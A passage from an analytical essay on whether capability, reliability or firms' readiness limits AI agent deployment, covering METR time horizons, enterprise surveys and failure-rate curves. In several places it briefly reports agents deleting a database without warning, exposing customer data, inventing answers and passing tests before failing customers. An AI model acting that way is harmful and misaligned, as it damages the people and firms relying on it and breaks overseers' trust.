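The 80% horizon is also an average over tasks, so it would not distinguish agent A from agent B. METR breaks down GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

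That breakdown supports the capability view more than it first appears to. If GPT-5 had no inconsistency and always succeeded on the tasks where its results were mixed, its success rate at that length would be about 67%. To reach 80%, it would also have to solve tasks that it failed in every run, and those are failures of capability.

Longer task horizons may in turn depend on reliability. Kwa and colleagues list "greater reliability and self-awareness in task execution" among the causes of the growth they measured, along with better reasoning and better use of tools. An agent that corrects its own mistakes will finish more long tasks, which appears as greater capability on a chart of task length. Capability and reliability can therefore rise together because developers made agents more reliable, so their parallel growth doesn't show that reliability improves without separate work.

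Horizons also leave out much of what Rabanser and colleagues mean by reliability. METR's curve doesn't show whether an agent's confidence matches its results or whether its failures do lasting harm, so an agent could double both horizons and still delete a database without warning.

### The update of November 2026

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best agents could not do, and in its February progress report it described the revised set as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of measurements, which focuses on abilities that matter for AI research. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

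The new tasks include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set, and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase each year. If the working week is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, and the 50% horizon is still five times the 80% horizon, the 80% horizon would be about one working day.

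Naam uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, to extend METR's 80% series to the latest models, which implies a similar length of about nine hours. However, he puts the equivalent for research work inside OpenAI at only 16 minutes.

Agents did much worse when the work called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

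Newsroom America's two accounts of the test-design results are hard to reconcile. It reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but also that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The bar may be lower than what the staff would call useful, or the staff may have been judging designs from older models. Either way, the best models have improved, but none is clearly good at designing tests.

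Failures of this sort fit the capability view's account of what limits agents. An agent that never produces a useful design already fails consistently, so making it more consistent would not help. But such failures also weaken the forecast that reliability will arrive on schedule. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a reward strengthens whatever worked. Such training is easy to set up in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and harder where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. The regular growth in METR's two series comes from tasks that suit this training. Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks without a clear check.

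METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Even if the 80% horizon tracks the 50% horizon in every occupation, it may be a working day in one and a few minutes in another.

### What developers' revenue shows

Supporters of the capability view can also point out that agents already bring in a lot of revenue at their present reliability. Anthropic's run rate, which scales up recent revenue to a full year, reportedly rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. A run rate is not audited revenue, and it assumes that recent sales will continue. Even so, a fivefold rise in about five months is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the reliability view, which holds that earnings stay small because people need to double-check everything. Princeton's overall reliability scores had risen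 only slowly over two years, so a sudden jump in reliability probably does not explain the growth.

However, the sums are compatible with careful checking. If each review costs $30, as in the earlier example, an agent that succeeds on half its $100 tasks is worth $20 a task, while one that succeeds on 80% is worth $50. The value more than doubles even though a person still reads every result, so revenue can grow quickly through augmentation alone.

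OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily even though the agents often fail. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. That month, agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. These researchers work for the company that makes the agents, and they don't pay list prices themselves. But they evidently find agents valuable at a success rate too low for unsupervised use in most serious work, and OpenAI still describes people as a core part of its research.

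Unreliability can increase a developer's revenue, because customers usually pay for failed attempts too. An operator who runs an agent five times and keeps the one result that passes a test pays for all five attempts. At 90 cents per attempt, as in the *KISS Sorcar* experiment, the five attempts cost $4.50, which is still far less than the value of a $100 task.

Revenue is thus good evidence that agents are worth paying for, but weak evidence of how much work they automate, because a customer whose staff read every line an agent writes can receive the same bill as one whose staff read none of it. To distinguish these cases, a developer would have to report how much of its agents' work took effect without review and how many hours people spent reviewing the rest.

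## The view that firms, data and cost are the main limit

The remaining explanation is that the firms buying agents aren't ready to use them. Even an agent that never made a mistake would do little for a company that keeps its data in unconnected systems, has never written down how its staff do their work, and can't afford to connect the agent to everything it needs. An executive at a life sciences company told the consulting firm Deloitte that "the bottleneck is not only AI technology" and gave equal weight to culture, ways of operating and skills.

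### Why a perfect agent could still stall

Suppose a firm wants an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent must match each invoice with an order and a delivery. If the orders are in one system, the deliveries in another and the agreed discounts in a manager's email, an agent that can open only the first system can't work out the right amount, however well it reasons. Even with access to all three, it needs permission to make payments, and the firm has to decide who is responsible for mistakes. If each payment still waits a week for a signature that the old process requires, suppliers get their money no sooner than before.

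Executives interviewed by Deloitte described obstacles including poorly documented processes, inconsistent data and entrenched habits. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) looked at banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers and found that deploying agents often depended on earlier work to clean up data, document processes and improve internal software. Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves.

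Cost can stop a perfect agent too. The earlier formula for the value of handing over a task left out the price of running the agent, r, and the one-off cost of preparing the firm for it, F. Spread over N tasks, these change the value per task to

V = p·b − (1 − p)·L − m − r − F/N.

The argument that cost is the main limit is strongest where failures are cheap. Suppose the preparation costs $500,000, the firm has 2,000 tasks a year worth $100 each, and running costs are negligible. A perfect agent that nobody checks recovers the outlay in 2.5 years. In the job where a failure costs $50, an agent with a 95% success rate takes about 2.7 years. Making that agent perfect would bring the break-even date forward by less than three months, while halving the preparation cost would bring it forward by 16 months. In the job where a failure costs $900, the 95% agent takes five years, and either change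 would cut that to 2.5. An agent with a 90% success rate would never recover the money in that job, however cheap the preparation was.

Many firms can't wait two and a half years. An AI architect at a healthcare company told Deloitte that redesigning processes was too expensive, because only "layering", or adding agents to existing processes, could show a return within three to six months. The usual comparison is with electricity. Early factory owners often replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old layout. Much of the gain came decades later, when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Firms that layer agents onto old processes may be at the same early stage. In Deloitte's survey, 31% of leaders expected their organisations to have rebuilt about half of their processes around agents within two years, and 74% expected it within four.

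A weakness of the comparison is that firms routinely hire people into the same disorder. A new accounts clerk also finds scattered records and undocumented rules, but asks colleagues, learns where the discounts are and starts paying invoices within weeks. Disorder stops an agent partly because it isn't yet capable of doing the same. Unreliability also adds to the preparation cost, since firms build approval steps and activity logs to catch the errors they expect. Permissions, legal responsibility and tight budgets would remain even with a perfect agent, but these are only some of the obstacles listed.

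### What large surveys found

Deloitte surveyed 501 people in the United States between April and June 2026, from senior managers to top executives, in five industries. All of them worked on their organisation's agent strategy, and every organisation was at least piloting agents, so the sample excluded firms that had considered agents and declined. Of the organisations, 42% were testing agents or had a few in use, 43% were extending them to more departments, and 15% had reached what Deloitte calls scaled, orchestrated use of many agents. When Deloitte asked what stood in the way of scaling, 72% of leaders named data that were scattered or hard to reach, 70% said they couldn't trust and govern agents, and 67% said that integration was too costly and complex.

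With 501 respondents, the two-point gap between data and trust could easily be chance. The overlap between the answers matters more than their order. Since 72% and 70% add up to 142%, at least 42% of the leaders must have named both. Their organisations would still face an obstacle if only the data improved or only the agents became more trustworthy.

Deloitte also asked leaders how prepared their organisations were. *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), the announcement of the results, reports that 21% considered their business processes prepared, the lowest share for any area, compared with 48% for technology infrastructure and 42% for data. Even among organisations that had scaled agents, only 46% of leaders considered their processes prepared. The rest had scaled anyway, which suggests that unprepared processes slow firms down without stopping them.

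The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed more people in more countries. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations, collected between 4 May and 8 June. The respondents came from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, and McKinsey weighted their answers by each country's share of world output. Among the 595 respondents at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one department, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at about 22%.

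In the same survey, 37% of respondents said AI had raised their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same share as in 2025. The question covered all AI, so it can't isolate the effect of agents on earnings. One in five said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, and about one in ten said costs had limited its use of agents. Cost therefore seems to limit use at a minority of firms, though people whose firms never started a project because of its price might not describe their use as limited.

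McKinsey's best evidence for the organisational view comes from its "high performers", the 6% of respondents who attribute at least 5% of earnings to AI and call its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of them said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned how work flows, compared with a quarter of other respondents. Tara Balakrishnan of McKinsey concludes that the limiting factor is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change". However, the group has only 92 people, and those who see large gains from AI may also be more likely to call a change fundamental. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in this conclusion because, like Deloitte, it sells advice on reorganising companies.

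Still, firms everywhere can buy much the same models, so differences between firms must come at least partly from the firms or their work. In some firms, failures do less damage or results are easier to check. But better technology probably explains much of the rise among large firms from 27% to 40% in a single year, although another year of practice must have helped. Models improved a great deal that year, and it is hard to believe that the firms' data and processes improved as quickly.

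The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has a far larger sample, of more than 1.2 million firms, and collects answers every two weeks. Fortune (2025) reported in September 2025 that AI use among large companies had declined in this survey. Kelly Monahan of the Upwork Research Institute told the magazine that people were finding they needed to check AI's facts, because even the best models still made things up 10% to 12% of the time. Her comment fits the view that reliability is the main limit, though Upwork earns its money from human freelancers. The survey figures don't show why use declined, and they cover AI in general, not agents. A decline in 2025 is also weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

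### A sudden fall in trust

In an August 2026 survey by the technology news outlet VentureBeat, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or were building towards this within a year. That was down from 75% in July. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

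The August figure includes both the 32% that already allowed such changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% that were working towards it. The sample was also small. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) gives 140 respondents for August, but 16% had no autonomous agents, leaving about 118 that did. For July, the website Renascence gives 108 enterprises. A 19-point fall would be unlikely to arise by chance in random samples of this size, but both groups were self-selected VentureBeat readers and panel members, and different people answered each month.

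Plumb points out that the fall also appeared among people with the final say on AI purchases, from 88% to 61%, so the larger share of such people in August doesn't explain it. But if Renascence's figure is right, the July sample included fewer than 50 of these people. An earlier round, in VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), found that two-thirds of 157 enterprises allowed or planned unreviewed changes. That round may have counted firms differently, but if the rounds are comparable, July was unusually high and the real decline was smaller. Spending plans hardly changed, with 31% of respondents in July and 30% in August expecting human review to be the reliability expense that would grow most.

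Agents' reliability and firms' data did not get much worse within a month. Either firms reacted to some event or the two groups differed, and the survey doesn't show which.

In another result from August, 61% of organisations that test agents before release reported at least one case in the previous year in which an agent or other language-model feature passed the tests and then failed a customer. This is more direct evidence about reliability, since respondents were reporting events rather than their opinions of what holds them back. Such failures are a reason to keep a person in charge of approval even where data and integration are in good order.

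### Surveys by companies with something to sell

SnapLogic (2026), which sells software for connecting company systems, announced that 54% of enterprises had abandoned AI projects because their business value was unclear. The research firm 3GEM surveyed 1,000 IT decision-makers in the United States, Britain and Germany for SnapLogic in July and August 2026. The 54% figure doesn't distinguish firms that dropped one project from firms that dropped all of them. TechRadar's *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'* describes these as agentic AI projects, but SnapLogic's statement of the finding refers only to AI projects. TechRadar also repeats SnapLogic's explanation that poor data foundations are to blame, which is the problem SnapLogic's software addresses.

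Other vendors have also identified the main obstacle as one that their own products address. Dynatrace, which sells software monitoring tools, surveyed 919 senior leaders and found that the main barriers were security, privacy or compliance (52%) and the technical difficulty of managing agents at scale (51%), according to ITPro's *Half of agentic AI projects are still stuck at the pilot stage*. Dynatrace recommends better monitoring. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), from a company that sells tools for catching AI errors, calls reliability "the weakest layer". These findings may still be true, since a company may have chosen its product because the problem is real. But the three vendors each named a different obstacle that matches what they sell, so none of their findings is good evidence about which obstacle is the largest.

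The wording of questions also has a large effect. In SnapLogic's survey, 90% said they trust, or would trust, the work of agents, while 70% in Deloitte's named an inability to trust and govern them. SnapLogic also reports that 85% of enterprises are deploying agents at scale or are fully prepared to, far above Deloitte's 15%. Different samples explain part of the gap, but so do phrases such as "would trust" and "fully prepared", which let respondents answer yes without having handed over any work. Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026) is the most extreme case, because nearly all of its 200 leaders agreed only that they would let agents change live systems under some conditions, which would be hard to reject without saying that no conditions could ever be enough.

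### The claim that 95% of pilots failed

The best-known figure in this debate comes from NANDA, a project on AI agents at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, wrote that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. News reports turned this into the claim that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail, and technology shares fell. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, noted that the reasons the report gave for failure had less to do with the technology itself. *The GenAI Divide* is now commonly cited in support of the organisational view.

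The research, which ran from January to June 2025, combined a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviews with people from 52 organisations, and questionnaires from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. The 95% figure covers only task-specific tools, which a firm builds or buys and embeds in its work. Of the organisations, 60% had looked into such tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. Success meant that users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit.

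Wiblin (2026) points out that 80% of the organisations in the MIT AI study had never run a pilot. A quarter of those that had run one succeeded, so the study's own figures give a pilot failure rate of 75%. That rate counts projects that broke even or brought a modest benefit as failures. Penn (2025), in *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure*, quotes the study's warning that six months may be too short to judge complex systems.

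The sample is too small to support either percentage. Wiblin infers that the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, which would make it two or three organisations. If it was three, and the 52 were a random sample, the true share could be from about 1% to 16%. For three successes among ten pilots, the range is roughly 7% to 65%. LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what’s going wrong?* (2025) reports an objection from Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, that the report never explains how it arrived at 95%. Wiblin adds that all four people behind the report were developing or selling the kind of agent technology it recommends as the solution, and that the report did not disclose this.

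Later evidence shows that many AI projects fail, but it doesn't confirm the 95% figure. S&P Global (2025) reports that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives before putting them into use rose from 17% to 42%. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, which ran in the weeks when the NANDA report appeared, the share of respondents crediting AI with some effect on earnings was close to the 37% found in 2026. Both surveys rely on self-reports, but a third of firms reporting some gain is hard to reconcile with 95% getting zero return.

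The report also supports the organisational view less clearly than its reputation suggests. When Challapally and colleagues asked people to rate the barriers to wider use, unwillingness to adopt new tools came first and concern about the quality of the model's output second. They attribute the failures mainly to a lack of capability, because most tools don't remember feedback or adapt to their setting. One lawyer preferred ChatGPT for drafts to the $50,000 contract-analysis tool her firm had bought, although the tool's vendor claimed to use the same underlying model. She trusted neither for sensitive contracts, and complained that ChatGPT repeated its mistakes.

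General chatbots did much better in the report than embedded tools. Half of the organisations had piloted one and 40% had implemented one, a success rate of about 80% among pilots, though it isn't clear that the strict definition of success also applied to chatbots. If the gap is real, the reliability view would explain it at least as well as the organisational one, because a person normally reads a chatbot's answer before using it, while an embedded tool often feeds its output straight into the next step.

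### Why the answers fit all three views

"Trust" is the vaguest term. A manager who doesn't trust an agent may think that it makes too many errors, that an attacker could trick it into revealing data, or that the firm would have to pay if the agent gave a customer bad advice. Fewer errors would resolve the first worry but only partly help with the others, which require security and a decision about liability. Deloitte's item combines trusting agents with governing them, so a leader whose company has no rules for agents gives the same answer as a leader who has watched one fail. Randall Hunt, Caylent's chief technology officer, argues that the open question is now "authority, not accuracy", but how much authority a firm gives an agent depends partly on how often the agent is wrong.

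Even a report of an actual failure can be hard to classify. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* describes a survey of 2,527 decision-makers by Sinch, a vendor of communications software, in which 74% had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after launch. The leading cause was exposure of customer data, followed by invented answers or risk to the brand. An agent that shows one customer another's address may have ignored an instruction, or the firm may have wrongly given it access to those records. Both would count as data exposure, although the first is unreliability and the second is poor integration.

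Respondents can also choose only from the answers they are given. Data came first on Deloitte's list, but neither data nor cost is among the five top barriers that Challapally and colleagues present. A commentary for Fortune (2026) describes a survey in which business buyers asked for tools that connect to their existing systems, not for smarter models. They also asked for AI that carries out whole workflows without waiting for a person, which would be of little use to them unless it were reliable.

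People outside management may emphasise different concerns. In an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, unreliability was the most cited concern. This gives some support to the reliability view, and the sample is far larger than in any of the business surveys except the Census Bureau's. But the study records individuals' worries, and someone can worry about errors and still use a tool every day, so it doesn't show what keeps firms from handing over work.

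### An experiment that could separate them

A large firm with many similar offices could test the three views by changing one obstacle at a time. An insurer, for example, might have offices that all process the same kind of claim with the same agent. Before an office sees any result, the experimenters would run the agent five times on each claim and have an expert determine the right answer. They could then simulate a better agent by correcting some of its results.

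| Change in a randomly chosen office | How to make it | View that predicts the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| A more consistent agent | Correct its errors only on claims it gets right in some of the five runs, and tell staff which kinds of claim it still fails | Unreliability is the main limit |
| A more capable agent | Correct its errors only on claims it gets wrong in all five runs | Capability is the main limit |
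| A better-prepared office | Connect the data, document the process and remove needless approvals | Firms, data and cost are the main limit |
| Protection from liability | Have head office pay for any error | The problem with "trust" is liability, not error rates |

The main outcome would be the share of claims that take effect without review, along with staff hours spent on review and the total cost of each correct result. Some offices should get several changes at once. Suppose 10% of claims take effect without review at the start, 15% with a more consistent agent, 15% with better preparation, and 60% with both. Most of the gain would then come from combining the two changes, and there would be no single main limit.

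Staff would need time to notice that an agent had improved. After n results without an error, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. An office would therefore need 300 results without an error to rule out a failure rate above 1% at that confidence level, which would take about two months at 2,000 claims a year. Redesigning a process can take years, so a short experiment would understate the benefit of preparation.

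Developers and their customers could run a cheaper study with records they already have. A new model reaches all firms at about the same time, while their data and processes stay the same. If the amount of unreviewed work then rises at every firm, the technology was the main limit. If it rises only at firms whose data were already connected, both the technology and firms' data matter. If it rises at none, the organisational view gains considerable support. But new models usually improve in capability and consistency together, so this study could not show which of those two matters more.

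## How success rates fall as tasks get longer

METR (2026) estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. But a firm that wants to stop reviewing an agent's work needs to know the task length at which the agent almost never fails. METR has too few tasks to measure that length directly, so estimating it requires extrapolating from a curve. Three reasonable curves that all have a 50% horizon of 12 hours give 99% horizons ranging from 37 seconds to ten minutes.

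### Chained steps

The simplest approach treats a task as a chain of steps, all of which must go right. An agent that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ. If p is 99%, it completes 70 steps with probability 0.99⁷⁰, or about one half. The longest chain it can complete at a success rate s has

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps, which is 69 for a success rate of 50% and only one for a success rate of 99%.

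*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that, by the same arithmetic, small gains in per-step reliability can greatly lengthen the tasks agents can complete. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, but it extends the chain that an agent completes half the time from 69 steps to 693. Time horizons can therefore grow steadily even as the gains per step shrink.

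The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk, that errors are independent, and that the agent never fixes one. Real agents violate all three assumptions. A coding agent that runs its tests can find and fix its mistakes, so it can succeed at long tasks more often than the formula predicts. Errors also cluster. An agent may misread its instructions and make a dozen related mistakes in one attempt, then make none in the next. For a given average error rate per step, clustering leaves more attempts free of errors, which also raises the success rate on long tasks.

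### Three curves for one agent

The same reasoning works with time in place of steps. Task length is still measured by how long the task takes a human. The hazard rate is the chance that an agent fails in the next unit of task length, given that it hasn't failed so far.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the hazard rate is constant. If the agent has a chance r of failing in each minute, it succeeds on a task of t minutes with probability (1 − r)^t. Writing T for the 50% horizon turns this into

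S(t) = 2^(−t/T).

This is the same formula as radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds on half of 12-hour tasks succeeds on a quarter of 24-hour ones.

A Weibull curve, which statisticians use to study survival times, lets the hazard rate change with length:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^κ).

Here the hazard rate is proportional to t^(κ−1), so it is constant when the shape parameter κ equals 1, rises when κ is above 1, and falls when κ is below 1. With κ at 0.6, the hazard rate falls by about a quarter each time the task length doubles.

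The third curve is the logistic one from METR's method, S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β). On this curve, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor. A slope of 0.6 per doubling corresponds to a β of about 0.87 and a factor of about 1.8. The hazard rate also falls with length if β is 1 or less.

Solving each equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p. The table shows the results for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

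| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic, slope 0.6 | Weibull, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (formula) | T·log₂(1/p) | T·((1−p)/p)^(1/β) | T·(log₂(1/p))^(1/κ) |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 232 min | 145 min | 109 min |
| 90% | 109 min | 57 min | 31 min |
| 99% | 10 min | 3.6 min | 37 seconds |
| 99.9% | 62 seconds | 15 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

Because all three curves pass through 50% at 12 hours, a curve with less risk late in a task must have more of it early. A falling hazard rate therefore makes short tasks riskier. On one-minute tasks, the Weibull agent fails 1.3% of the time and the constant-hazard agent 0.1%. On 24-hour tasks, the Weibull agent does better, succeeding 35% of the time compared with 25% for the constant-hazard agent.

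The choice of curve matters more when failures cost more. In the earlier $900 job, which needs a 90% success rate to break even without checks, the longest task worth giving to an agent is 109 minutes on one curve and 31 minutes on another. In the $50 job, which needs only a 33% success rate, the limit is between 19 and 27 hours on all three curves, so the choice makes little practical difference to a firm.

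### How well each curve fits

Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull and logistic curves to METR's results in January 2026, and reran the analysis in February when METR released new data. The Weibull shape parameter was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. Larger and more capable models had lower hazard rates overall, but Hamilton found no link between a model's size and its shape parameter. If that holds, scaling up models lowers the hazard rate by the same factor at every task length.

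The Weibull and logistic curves fitted about equally well. Each was the better fit for seven models, and an analysis of all the models together slightly favoured the logistic. The curves are almost identical between success rates of 20% and 80%, where most of the information lies.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026), Ord gave up the constant hazard rate because of Hamilton's results, mainly the finding that every model had a shape parameter significantly below 1. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve to the logistic one because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

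Ord puts the Weibull 99% horizon at one-twentieth of the logistic one, but in the table it is about one-sixth. The ratio depends on the fitted slopes. With the logistic slope held at 0.6, lowering the Weibull shape from 0.6 to 0.51 produces Ord's ratio. Raising the shape to 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range, gives a Weibull 99% horizon of six and a half minutes, longer than the logistic one.

Even if we settle on the logistic curve, it gives strange results at 99%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports a separate logistic fit for each model in METR's data. In these fits, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 11 hours, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has one of about 5.5 hours. But the slope for Opus 4.6 is much shallower, so its implied 99% horizon is about 20 seconds, compared with about 100 seconds for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

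METR has found one cause of such shallow slopes. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by flattening everywhere. METR recalculated the horizons of Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

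METR also tried a curve that caps the success rate at 99.5%, because people fail even trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts. With that cap, the predicted success rate never reaches 99.9%, however short the task. A logistic curve with one slope for all models was best at predicting results on tasks left out of the fit, and the Weibull curve did about as well as most of the others.

These disagreements look smaller when measured in waiting time. Suppose horizons keep doubling every four months and the shape of the curve stays fixed. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours then needs about six doublings, or two years, to reach 99% on 12-hour tasks if the hazard rate is constant. On the Weibull curve it needs about ten, or nearly three and a half years. Proponents of the capability view can therefore accept the more pessimistic curve and still expect high reliability within a few years,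 but only if growth continues at its recent pace.

### Whether agents get safer as a task proceeds

Taken literally, a falling hazard rate means that an agent that gets through its first hour without failing is less likely to fail in its second hour than it was in its first. Hamilton finds this reassuring and suggests that agents succeed by overcoming problems as they go. An operator who believed this might review the early part of each task closely and the later part less closely.

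METR's data record only whether an agent completed a whole task, so they don't show how its risk of failure changes during the task. The apparent risk of failure between the first hour and the second comes from comparing one-hour tasks with separate two-hour tasks, which may differ in difficulty as well as length. Hamilton accepts that the data cannot separate the two effects.

A mix of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard rate appear to fall even when it is constant within each task. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The average success rate is then 73% on one-hour tasks, 58% on two-hour tasks, 36% on eight-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks. The apparent hazard rate falls from 27% in the first hour to about 4% an hour between eight and 16 hours, because nearly all the long tasks that the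 agent completes are easy.

Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper, and he made a similar point about people. They succeeded on more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, while a constant hazard rate would have predicted about 6%. This may be because people recover from mistakes better than agents do, but METR's human results also combine individuals of different ability, which would produce the same pattern.

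METR's tasks clearly vary in difficulty. Zhao notes that all of an agent's runs on a task have the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. But length is an uneven guide to difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI models and finds that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. An agent may thus be almost as likely to fail a three-minute task as a half-hour one. Two of the three 99% horizons in the table lie in this range, where shortening a task does little to raise the success rate.

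Such variation can even affect the 80% horizon. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted a model in which tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes for tasks chosen at random. METR's figure was 15 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own model, which also lets difficulty vary, gave recent agents 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in METR's estimates of human time as differences in difficulty. For 29% of the tasks, METR used an expert's estimate instead of timing people.

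Repeated runs of the same task can separate mixed difficulty from a changing hazard rate. If the hazard rate within a task is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same kind, because both require getting through two hours at the same risk. If the rate falls during the task, success at the two-hour task is more likely than two one-hour successes, because the second hour is safer than the first. If the rate rises, it is less likely.

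Zhao applied this comparison to METR's published runs and found no clear case of the hazard rate falling during a task. For GPT-5 on the revised tasks, succeeding twice was about as hard as succeeding once at a task 1.4 times as long (95% interval 1.2 to 1.7), which points to a rising rate. Zhao's main analysis found a similar result for nine of the ten leading models in the revised data, but the result was not clear for any of the ten when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

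The case for a rising hazard rate is therefore weak. Zhao's test also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even if those assumptions hold, the result might mean only that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. To distinguish this from a rising hazard rate, testers would have to run the same task at several lengths, but METR's data contain each task at only one. Still, Zhao proves that a curve like METR's is compatible with a constant or rising hazard rate within every task. This removes the main reason for thinking that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task.

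### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues examined what happens during long tasks. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so any failure had to be in carrying out the plan.

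All but the two smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. But when models answered without writing out any reasoning, even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts by turn 15. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would not reach that point until turn 69.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, even though every turn was equally hard. Sinha and colleagues suspected that the models might be struggling with the growing conversation history or imitating their own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, they replaced the models' past answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, large models stayed nearly perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call "self-conditioning", and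 making the models larger did not help.

Self-conditioning begins only after a first mistake, so it cannot explain why that mistake happens. It matters in work where one mistake does not make the whole task fail. An agent that has entered one wrong figure in a spreadsheet could still notice and correct it, but if the error also makes further errors more likely, recovery becomes less likely. The chained-step formula rules out recovery, whereas these results suggest that recovery is possible but gets harder as errors build up.

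Models trained to reason before answering did not become less accurate after earlier mistakes. At turn 100, Qwen3's reasoning versions were as accurate after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones, possibly because they worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Removing older turns from the record helped the other models, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on those turns. Majority voting over several answers helped only slightly.

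Reasoning also allowed far longer chains within a single answer. Sinha and colleagues looked for the largest number of words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, without reasoning, reached no more than six. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would make about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and adding up numbers is much simpler than most work. Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed attempts on three agent benchmarks. They estimated that a pattern like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in a simulated household, but they caution that these judgements are subjective. The firmest result of the addition experiment is that risk can rise within a task for some models and stay level for others,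 so no single hazard curve is likely to suit every agent.

### How many short tasks would settle the 99% question

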